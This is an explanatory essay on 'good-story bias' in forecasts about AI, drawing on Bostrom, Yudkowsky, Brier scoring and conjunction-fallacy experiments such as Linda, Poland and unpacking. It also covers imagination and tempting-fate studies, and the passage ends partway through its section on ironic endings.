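# How a taste for stories biases forecasts about AI

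## What does it mean for a forecast to be shaped by a story?

Good-story bias is the tendency to overestimate the probability of futures that would make a good story. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might end, and writers on artificial intelligence have since adopted it. People who expect an AI catastrophe and people who dismiss one can each accuse the other of favoring a good story over the evidence.

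Those arguments mostly concern two kinds of forecast. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published values of P(doom) cover nearly the whole range. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put his below 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts his above 95%. Part of the spread arises because people mean different things by doom, and because some assume that superhuman AI arrives while others include the chance that it never does. Still, people this far apart can't all be right. Before attributing anyone's number to a story, it helps to know what makes a probability wrong.

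### Scoring a probability

A single dry day doesn't refute a forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain, since she left a 30% chance that it would stay dry. Judging her requires looking at many forecasts together. She is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so it should rain on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave 70%. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by saying "30%" every morning, but that forecast doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

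The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both faults. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it rains.

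A little algebra gives the cost of a bias. If an event's real chance is p and the forecaster states q, her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) part comes from luck, which no skill can remove. The squared part is zero only when she states the true probability. Suppose the events happen 20% of the time, but she raises her estimates from 20% to 35% because the outcomes would make good plots. Her expected score worsens from 0.16 to 0.1825. The added 0.0225 is small next to the 0.16 that comes from luck, so it would take many forecasts to detect.

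### The inside view and the outside view

Forecasters usually advise starting from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a relevant set of past cases, called the reference class. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he came to take base rates seriously. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He rated their own team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote his own estimate, but it hadn't occurred to him to use it. The team finished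 the book eight years later.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called forecasting from the particulars of a case the "inside view". Here, those particulars were the chapters in hand and a sketchy plan for the rest. The "outside view" is forecasting from the record of similar cases. Kahneman warns against reading much into the textbook example, where the accuracy of the outside view was "surely a fluke". He makes the more modest general argument that a properly chosen reference class gives the forecaster a roughly correct estimate, which she can then adjust.

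The inside view matters here because a plan is a small story. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo trace overly optimistic forecasts to an inside view that "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios". Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* describes a study by the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues. One group described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and on average expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a finishing date, expected to be done four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the detailed plans apparently changed only the forecasts.

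The weak point of the outside view is choosing the reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a spectrum from easy choices to hard ones. An insurer pricing a policy has records on thousands of similar drivers. A forecaster who wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could group the case with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think no usable class exists for extinction caused by AI. People propose animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Daniel Kokotajlo objects in *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay on the site of the Center on Long-Term Risk, that people now apply the label to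 so many habits of thought that he would rather drop it. Kahneman's argument supports only the narrow habit of forecasting from the frequency of similar events.

Track records won't reveal a bias about AI catastrophe in time to be useful, so one has to examine what moved the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. Each forecasts a different set of events. It would take something like a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score. A forecaster could therefore inflate rare and dramatic risks for a lifetime and still score well. A confident estimate of one in a million is also hard to check, since nobody can score a forecast of extinction after the event.

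### Bostrom's suggestion

In a short passage on good-story bias, Bostrom supposes that television, films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are plausible. He thinks this reasonable, because so much of what people hear about the future is fiction. If so, scenarios that make good stories will feel familiar, and people will mistake that familiarity for likelihood. His example is that hardly any films show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning and without another civilization replacing it. That may be much more probable than human heroes repelling an invasion of monsters or robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Because audiences seldom encounter the idea, they come to think it far-fetched.

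Bostrom advises anyone who suspects this bias in herself to raise her credence in boring hypotheses and lower it in dramatic ones. He applies this to existential risks, his term for outcomes that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The correction should shift probability towards the risks that are hardest to sell as stories, and it might also raise the total probability of existential risks.

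Bostrom doesn't derive that last step. A footnote elsewhere in the paper suggests a reason: fiction about disasters seems to lean towards happy endings, with exceptions like *Dr. Strangelove*. If films have inflated the odds of a last-minute rescue, removing the inflation leaves more room for extinction. But an uneventful century would also make a dull film, so the correction should raise its probability too. Suppose someone gives 10% to a dramatic catastrophe, 1% to a quiet one, 30% to a narrow escape and 59% to nothing much happening. If she halves both dramatic entries and rescales everything to sum to 100%, the total for catastrophe falls from 11% to 7.5%. To push it above 11%, she would also have to decide that she had underrated the quiet catastrophe more than fourfold. The "possibly" in Bostrom's claim is therefore an important qualification, and he reports no experiment that would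 settle the matter. He calls the psychology of risk perception "messy" and its data on bias ambiguous.

### Yudkowsky's fallacy

Generalization from fictional evidence means treating events in novels or films as if they were observations of how the world behaves. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky starts from Bostrom's extinction example and argues that correcting for particular distortions isn't enough. A novelist has to choose one course of events and specify details as small as the colour of a character's earrings, whereas a forecaster can admit ignorance and spread probability over many outcomes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a spoof in which a space adventurer carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a shimmering black discus with 45%.

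Few people believe the films are true. Fans of *The Terminator* did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, the date of its nuclear war. But when people discuss building a very smart AI, some of these fans ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film were a historical case like the fall of a fourteenth-century Italian city-state.

Yudkowsky also argues that stories misdirect attention. Asking whether AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, picks one very specific possibility out of an enormous number. He calls it a 100-bit proposition, meaning roughly that it would take a hundred yes-or-no answers to single it out. Nearly all the evidence needed to justify believing such a thing is needed just to make it worth considering, and anyone who takes the question from a film is considering it without that evidence. Even a firm "no" keeps the conversation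 on robot armies and away from what other kinds of mind someone might build.

Most of the evidence here comes from conversations Yudkowsky has had. In one, he caught himself protesting that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel was weak only because the man had lost most of his hardware. He corrected himself by reasoning that Vinge's choice to write the character that way might be slight evidence of what Vinge expected, but the character's misfortunes are not evidence of anything. Measuring how much films change people's estimates would take experiments.

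### Three different pulls

The forum LessWrong, where much of the later discussion took place, defines the bias more broadly than Bostrom did. Its page *Good-Story Bias* describes people optimizing predictions to sound good as stories "when nature optimizes for no such thing". Even someone who had never seen a film could do this. The term covers at least three different influences on forecasts, and the experimental support for them varies a good deal.

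A forecast with names, dates and interlocking causes can feel likelier than a bare statement of the same outcome, even though every added detail is one more thing that has to come true. Judging the detailed version more probable is the conjunction fallacy. People may also expect events to end as stories do, with irony, a dramatic climax, or the arrogant and careless getting what they deserve. Familiarity from fiction can also make a forecast seem likelier, and this is the only mechanism Bostrom himself proposed.

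Detail, irony and resemblance to a film can easily occur separately. A month-by-month forecast of office software sales is very detailed, but it isn't ironic and doesn't resemble any film. "The inventor's own machine kills him" is ironic with almost no detail. We can therefore learn little about the influence of the other features from an experiment on one, and a forecast of AI catastrophe might be influenced by all of them or by none.

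### A test for bias

A forecast can resemble a story and still be right, because ironic and dramatic things do happen. What matters is whether the story-like feature carries any information about whether the forecast will come true, and Bayes's rule gives an exact answer. Write the probability as odds, so that 20% becomes 1 to 4. Then

odds after noticing the feature = odds before × P(feature | forecast true) / P(feature | forecast false)

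For example, the feature might be an ironic ending. If 60% of the forecasts that come true have one, against 30% of those that fail, the fraction is 2, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4 and the estimate should rise from 20% to 33%. If ironic endings are equally common in both groups, the fraction is 1 and the estimate should stay at 20%, so any shift the irony causes is an error. Setting the starting probability by how story-like the outcome is, which might be called using a narrative prior, is a mistake for the same reason.

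The fraction can also drop below 1. People may write down and pass on some forecasts because the evidence for them is good and others because they are dramatic. Drama would then be more common among forecasts that fail than among those that come true, so noticing it should lower the estimate that a forecast is right.

Whether a detail should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster already knows. Suppose a captain boasts that his ship is unsinkable. Boastful captains may well lose more ships, if they are slower to reduce speed near ice. But the boast adds little or nothing for a forecaster who already knows the ship's speed, its course and the ice reports. If the boast still makes the sinking feel more likely to that forecaster, it is because the sinking would be ironic.

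Philosophers say that the speed and the ice reports "screen off" the boast. William Roche and Elliott Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant* (2013), apply the idea to explanation. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and E the statement that H would explain O if both were true. Their thesis is that

P(H | O and E) = P(H | O)

Their example is smoking. Records show what share of people who developed lung cancer after 50 had smoked at least 10,000 cigarettes before that age, and this share is a good estimate of the chance that a new patient was such a smoker. The fact that smoking would explain the cancer doesn't change the estimate. The thesis is, if anything, easier to accept if we replace "would explain" with "would make a good story".

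Applied strictly to forecasts, though, it would rule out too much, because events in a good story cause one another, and causes matter. Climenhaga (2016), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, disputes the smoking example. The records cover only past patients. If smoking and cancer had no causal connection, the correlation in those records would be a huge fluke that nobody should expect to continue, and the next cancer patient would be no more likely to smoke than anyone else. Learning that a connection exists therefore does raise the probability that the next patient smokes. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, also holds that Roche and Sober's argument fails. Roche and Sober have replied to Climenhaga, and the dispute is unresolved.

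Climenhaga's point seems the right one to keep for forecasting. Someone who knows that a drought has struck, and then learns that droughts cut harvests and that short harvests raise prices, should think a rise in grain prices more likely. The coherence passes the test because there is independent reason to believe each link.

Internal consistency alone is much weaker evidence that a story is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes an old objection that for any coherent system of beliefs, one can conceive of others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. A competent writer could produce a coherent scenario in which AI progress stalls and an equally coherent one in which it keeps accelerating. The entry also uses the example of witnesses who independently tell the same story to explain when agreement is evidence.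 Suppose the story has a 10% chance of being true, and each of two witnesses is twice as likely to tell it if it is true as if it is false. Their reports raise the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If neither report is evidence by itself, the probability stays at 10%, however well the two match. The episodes in a single author's scenario are not independent, because the author wrote each one to fit the rest.

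## Why does a detailed, easily imagined future seem more likely?

The conjunction rule limits how probable a detailed forecast can be. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. The rule holds whether or not the events affect each other. Anyone who judges the pair more probable than A alone commits the conjunction fallacy, and an observer can tell this at once, without waiting decades for the outcome.

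Imagined futures often chain many developments together. A scenario might have ten, beginning with an AI company automating its own research and a rival government stealing the resulting model. If each development is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the first three all happening is 0.8³, or 51%. The chance falls to 33% for the first five and to about 11% for all ten. Each development would have to be about 93% likely for the whole scenario to have a 50% chance. A reader doesn't feel this decline, because she comes to the developments one at a time and finds each plausible given what came before. She may well be more convinced at the end than at the start.

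The 11% is the probability of that exact sequence. If the tenth development is that AI systems run most of the economy, that could also happen in other ways, so its probability is at least 11% and may be far higher. Critics who multiply the probabilities of a scenario's steps and then call its ending improbable are making a mistake too. The same caution applies to multi-step arguments about AI catastrophe.

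### Linda, Poland and a flood

The best-known evidence that people break the rule comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a fictional woman called Linda, a single, clever and outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who, as a student, had worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. People then ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the longer statement as more probable than the shorter one. So did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability. When 142 other undergraduates saw only those two statements, 85% still chose the longer one as more probable.

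Tversky and Kahneman explain this by representativeness, which is how well a person or outcome matches the picture someone already has. Adding that Linda is a feminist improves the match but lowers the probability. A separate group ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and their average ranking correlated at 0.98 with the ranking by probability. When the description said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

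The same paper includes two experiments on forecasts. In one, conducted in April 1982, 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimates (geometric means, which suit numbers spread over a wide range) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

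In July 1982 the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The first group's estimates averaged 0.14% and the second group's averaged 0.47%, more than three times as high.

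Neither event happened. Scoring the two averages as forecasts would give Brier scores that differ by only about 0.00002. We can detect the error only because we know how the two questions are logically related.

### Causes as details

In the flood and Poland questions, the added detail was a cause. To see how much the causal link mattered, Tversky and Kahneman told 115 undergraduates about a man picked at random from a health survey. They asked which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55, and 58% chose the second option. In another version, the second option was that one man had had a heart attack and an unrelated man was over 55, and 29% of 90 students chose it. The separate probabilities of the heart attack and the age were the same in both versions, but in the second version the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

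Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked the likelihood of several conclusions the police might reach. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the same conclusion added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. The researchers found that a motive has the most effect when it explains the act, is fairly likely in itself and wouldn't come to mind without prompting.

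Adding an obvious cause should therefore raise the estimate less, and the Istanbul forecasters' answers about oil are consistent with this. They gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices a 0.36% chance. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the gap was smaller than for Poland because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption will think of higher prices anyway.

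Tversky and Kahneman themselves linked representativeness to storytelling, writing that it "generally favors outcomes that make good stories or good hypotheses". Preferring detailed forecasts is partly reasonable, because people want forecasts to be informative as well as true. A forecast of 6–9% inflation may be more useful than one of 3–12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a speaker who is unsure of the facts may choose the message with the highest expected value, which is the information it gives if true multiplied by the probability that it is true. If a detailed forecast is worth 10 to a reader when correct and has a 50% chance of being correct, its expected value is 5. A vague forecast worth 4 with a 90% chance has an expected value of 3.6. By this measure the detailed forecast is the better one to publish, even though it is less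 likely to come true. A reader who assumes it was published because it was the most probable will overestimate its chances.

They doubt that this explains everything, since the fallacy also appears in numerical estimates and in bets. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probability. When a plan needs a chain of likely steps to succeed and could fail in many ways that are each unlikely, people overestimate its chance of success relative to failure. This applies to a dated path to advanced AI, because every step has to happen on time, and a chip shortage, a training method that stops working or a new law could cause a delay.

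### Listing the ways something could happen

A scenario joins its details with "and", while a list of the ways something could happen joins them with "or". Psychologists call such listing "unpacking", and a complete list shouldn't change the event's probability. "Death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident", but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability.

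Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the effect in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different numbers. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s stands for support, roughly the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Suppose someone considers "a major AI disaster this decade" and finds support of 2 for it and 8 for its absence. She says 20%. Then a questioner names an AI-run cyberattack, an engineered virus and a loss of control "or any other AI disaster", and the support she finds rises to 4. Her answer becomes 4/12, or 33%. Listing the ways a decade could pass without a disaster would push it back down. Neither list has to contain any new evidence.

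The effect can be large, even among professionals. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them divided a probability of 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which received an average of 50%. The others saw the same list with appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease added. These three and the new "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as the old "none of the above", but together they received 69%. Gastroenteritis received 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

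In this case the short list was probably the misleading one. Appendicitis is an obvious possible cause of pain in that spot, and a doctor who leaves it lumped into "none of the above" has underestimated its probability. Unpacking can therefore correct an estimate as well as inflate one, and we can't tell from the rise alone which has happened.

That defence applies less well to a second experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues. They asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack, and each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%. Every group's estimate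 also exceeded the frequencies in the medical literature. When 149 medical students estimated either his chance of surviving the hospital stay or his chance of dying during it, the two averages added up to 99%. People therefore overrate a specific possibility when they leave its alternatives lumped together, rather than simply inflating whatever they are asked about.

Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that the Tel Aviv physicians took the question itself as a hint that the outcome was likely, because the physicians knew that others were judging different outcomes. The effect also appears when people know that chance picked the question. In one experiment, people estimated the percentage of couples who have as many children as the last digit of the respondent's own phone number, and the estimates for the different digits summed to more than 100%. Philip Tetlock later found similar inflation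 when he took political experts through scenario exercises.

A survey that names one vivid AI outcome and groups all the others under "something else" has the same structure as the Tel Aviv questions. Even expert respondents may give the named outcome too high a probability.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

People can also raise their own estimate of an outcome by imagining it without details written by researchers. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation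 to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's season record showed no such effect. In both experiments, explaining the outcome as well as imagining it made no difference to students' answers.

Carroll attributes the effect to availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Carroll's samples were small, with about fifty people imagining each outcome, and one measure showed no effect. But later work supports the finding. In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and doing so strengthened their belief that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. The subscriptions are weaker evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, because someone who pictures enjoying a product may just want it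 more.

If being easy to imagine makes an event seem more likely, then trying and failing to picture it should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* by having people imagine catching an illness. Imagining the illness made it seem more likely when it was easy to picture and less likely when it was hard to picture. People may dismiss a sudden extinction like the one in Bostrom's example, which no film would show, partly because they have tried and failed to picture it. But the experiment only covered illness, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for extinction.

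How easily people imagine something can also matter when the evidence is statistical. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors considered a defendant's claim that an incriminating DNA match was a coincidence. They gave the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

Koehler's review of this research, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), proposes a different mechanism. To imagine or explain an outcome, a person temporarily assumes it is true and asks how well it would account for what she knows. Meanwhile, she frames the problem in terms of that outcome, reads the evidence in its favor and stops looking for alternatives. This makes her more confident in the outcome, and some of the added confidence remains afterwards. On this view, any task that makes someone treat a hypothesis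 as true raises confidence in it.

Reading a scenario seems to be such a task, because the reader has to accept that the model was stolen in chapter two before chapter three makes sense. By the last page, she has spent an hour imagining one future and no time imagining the others. Carroll's availability account also predicts that she will become more confident in that future, unless it is too strange for her to picture. The illness result fits the availability account slightly better.

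### Did people misread the question?

*What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?* (2020) points out that comparing "bank teller" with "feminist bank teller" requires no mathematics beyond seeing that the first group contains the second. Many psychologists therefore suspected that people had misunderstood the question. Someone who sees both statements might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. Ranking "feminist bank teller" higher would then not be a mistake.

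*Debating the conjunction fallacy* (Collins, 2019) quotes an essay in which Yudkowsky replies that even this reading wouldn't justify the ranking, because most bank tellers who demonstrated at college are probably not active feminists. This reply isn't convincing. The people ranking the statements rated Linda's feminism the most probable of all eight, so they could easily think that most bank tellers like her are active feminists. His other replies, taken from the 1983 paper, are much better. The longer statement still ranked as more probable when different people judged each statement, so nobody could compare the two. The average ranks were 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the bank teller, where lower means more probable.

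Tversky and Kahneman also made it explicit that the shorter statement covered both cases, by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even so, 57% of 75 students rated the feminist bank teller as more likely, and only 16% rated her as less likely. Tversky and Kahneman gave similar problems to 103 internists, who ranked possible symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom paired with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. The researchers then asked 62 of the internists whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said they hadn't.

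People can favor a more detailed outcome even when the question avoids the words "probable" and "and", which they might misunderstand. In one experiment, students were shown sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and could win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up in successive rolls. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does. But it has a higher share of green, which makes it look more typical of the die, and 65% of the 125 students playing for real money chose it.

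Still, misreading and inattention probably account for some of the 85% error rate. When students chose which statement about Linda they would bet $10 on, the error rate was 56%. It was 36% among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the two statements on a scale. A more demanding task may also increase errors. In *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, a 2026 conference poster, 56 people estimated how often colors, shapes and patterns occurred. Error rates reached the usual level only when people had to compare many statements or remember earlier answers, and fell when they judged a single pair.

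Gigerenzer (1991) objects more broadly that most of these so-called errors don't violate probability theory. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to frequencies in a long series of cases, so it is meaningless to give a probability that one particular woman is a bank teller. But anyone who accepts this can't state a P(doom) either, because there is only one future to forecast. Betting on the longer sequence of die rolls is a mistake on any view of probability, because the shorter sequence wins whenever the longer one does and sometimes when it doesn't.

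### Counting people instead of judging chances

Gigerenzer's allies argued, more practically, that the error should disappear if people think about numbers of cases. A good deal of evidence supports this, some of it in the 1983 paper. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked 117 students how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. The error rate fell to 11% when they also asked people to estimate the number of men over 55.

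The dispute then turned to whether counting removes the error or only reduces it. Kahneman and an opponent, Ralph Hertwig, ran experiments in 2001 with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, or were "bank tellers and feminists". Hertwig suspected that people took the second phrase to cover everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does, so the experimenters also tried "bank tellers and are feminists". Two of the three experiments supported Kahneman for Linda, but only one did for a second character, James.

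Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated this with 1,032 people recruited online, having registered their plans in advance. Each person answered only one version of the question about each character. These are the average answers out of 100:

| Character | Likely trait | Unlikely trait | Both, worded "and" | Both, worded "and are" |
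|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | Feminists: 58.4 | Bank tellers: 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| James | Artists: 36.2 | Republicans: 18.4 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

People still made the error about Linda when asked to count, giving the combination nearly twice the number they gave to bank tellers. The wording of "and" made no detectable difference. For James, the bohemian son of a musician and a painter, their estimate for the combination was slightly below their estimate for the unlikely trait, as it should be. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on context.

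The James figures are still odd. If 18.4 of every 100 people like him are Republicans and 15.2 are Republican artists, then about 83% of the Republicans are artists, yet another group estimated that only 36% of people like James are artists. The averages come from different people, so they don't prove that any one person's estimates were inconsistent. But they fit a warning in the 1983 paper that open violations of the rule are an extreme symptom of a more common problem. People can overestimate the likelihood of a combination that seems to fit without rating it as more likely than one of its parts.

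The remedy is hard to apply to a forecast about AI. One can picture sorting the 100 men in a survey into groups, but the next decade will happen only once, so there is no similar set of cases to sort.

### When a detail supplies a missing cause

A scenario can also show its reader a route to an outcome that she hadn't considered. If an analyst hasn't thought that an invasion of Poland might end relations between Washington and Moscow, she can reasonably raise her estimate of a break after reading a scenario that connects the two. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) defends such judgments on the grounds that people can learn from scenarios in this way.

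When people see both statements, learning something from the longer one can't explain their error, because what they learn applies to the shorter one too. Learning therefore can't explain the errors of the students who chose between two statements about Linda, or of the 58% in the heart attack problem. It may explain the difference between the Istanbul forecasts. Each group saw only one question, so the people who gave 0.47% may have been thinking about a cause that the people who gave 0.14% had overlooked. If so, we would expect causes that don't come to mind unprompted to have a larger effect, as they do.

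The professional analysts had probably thought of a Soviet invasion before, since Poland's government had declared martial law seven months earlier. But they may still have needed reminding, as the Stanford doctors apparently did with appendicitis. The experiment most like AI forecasting is therefore also one of the least conclusive about which group had the better estimate. It does show that two groups of professionals gave incompatible answers because one question included a cause.

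The conjunction rule still applies after a reader learns something new from a scenario. Once the analyst has read the scenario, she should judge a break in relations by any route to be at least as likely as an invasion followed by a break. Likewise, someone persuaded by an AI scenario should raise her estimate of its outcome at least to the probability she gives the whole scenario. If she rates the scenario as more probable than its outcome, new information can't explain why.

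### What people may be judging instead

One family of theories holds that people correctly judge which possibility the evidence supports more, instead of which is more probable. Suppose that of 10,000 women, 200 are bank tellers, and 20 of those are active feminists. Among 10,000 women who fit Linda's description, suppose 100 are bank tellers, and 60 of those are active feminists. The description halves the number of bank tellers and triples the number of feminist bank tellers. It is therefore evidence against Linda being a bank teller and for her being a feminist bank teller, even though the latter remains less probable (60 against 100). Philosophers call this kind of support confirmation. *A unified account of the conjunction fallacy by coherence* (2019) argues for an explanation based on coherence instead, meaning how well the parts fit together, because it covers causal examples like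 the flood as well as Linda. Trpin and Hartmann, in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, argue that both approaches have counterintuitive consequences in cases that nobody has yet tested.

Recent work with children suggests that people have to learn which details fit. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, cite their earlier finding that a character's description starts to affect children's errors only at about age ten. Their new studies compare judgments about people with judgments about poker chips. In a typical chip problem, a single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag of ten chips, two of them blue. On a two-player team, one player draws from a bag like that and the other from a bag with eight blue chips out of ten, and the team wins only if both draw blue. The single player's chance is 20% and the team's is 0.2 × 0.8,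 or 16%, but in an earlier experiment 29% of adults favored the team when the single player was unlikely to win. Adults who made more errors with chips also made more with people. In a study of 76 adults, thinking aloud reduced the errors about people but not the errors about chips, so slower thought seems to reduce the pull of a fitting description.

What someone already believes also affects which combinations seem to fit. Researchers at the University of Graz gave 500 people short scenarios about coronavirus conspiracies, miraculous healings and neutral subjects. People with stronger conspiracy beliefs made more conjunction errors only on the conspiracy scenarios, and more religious people only on the healing scenarios. *Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy* (2026) describes an experiment on the 2024 American presidential election in which people valued bets on both a winner and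 an economic result more than bets on a single event, especially when the pair suited their party, such as a Harris victory and an improving economy for Democrats. Detail may likewise make an AI takeover seem more likely, especially to readers who already fear one, and a collapse of the AI industry seem more likely, especially to those who already expect it.

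## Do people expect ironic, deserved or dramatic endings?

A forecast with hardly any detail can still feel like a story if its ending seems to answer what came before. For example, someone might expect rain because they left their umbrella at home, or a red light because they remarked on a run of green ones. Psychologists use the term "tempting fate" for presumptuous or careless acts that people feel invite an ironic bad outcome. *Better Safe Than Sorry*, by the science writer Matthew Hutson (2012), describes how Scott Ian, the guitarist of the metal band Anthrax, filled a prescription for antibiotics during the anthrax scare of 2001. Ian told a reporter, "I will not die an ironic death," though his band's name had no obvious bearing on his chance of infection.

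### The T-shirt and the unread assignment

The psychologists Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich tested this intuition in *Why people are reluctant to tempt fate* (2008). Their first experiment used a story about Jon, who has applied to several graduate schools and most wants to go to Stanford. In the version that Cognition and Culture's *Intuitive fatalism* describes, his optimistic mother sends him a Stanford T-shirt. He either wears it the next day or stuffs it at the bottom of a drawer until he hears back. Sixty-two students rated his chances of getting in at an average of 5.19 if he wore the shirt and 6.13 if he put it away.

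In the next experiment, 120 students imagined that they or a classmate had come to class with or without doing the reading. They rated how likely the professor was to call on that person, from 1 (not at all likely) to 10 (extremely likely). The average rating was 3.43 for someone who hadn't done the reading and 2.53 for someone who had. It made no difference whether students imagined themselves or a classmate, so personal nerves don't seem to explain the result.

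The T-shirt story is a cleaner test than the classroom story, because the admissions committee never sees what Jon is wearing. In the classroom, a student who hasn't done the reading may avoid the professor's eye, and some professors pick on students who do that. It could therefore be partly sensible to rate an unprepared student as more likely to be called on. Unfortunately, most of the later replications use the classroom story.

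In Risen and Gilovich's explanation, a rejection would hurt more if Jon had been wearing the shirt. People focus on bad prospects, especially ones that would hurt, so the rejection comes to mind easily. They then treat that ease as a sign that rejection is likely. Carroll used the same habit to explain why imagining a candidate's victory made it seem more probable.

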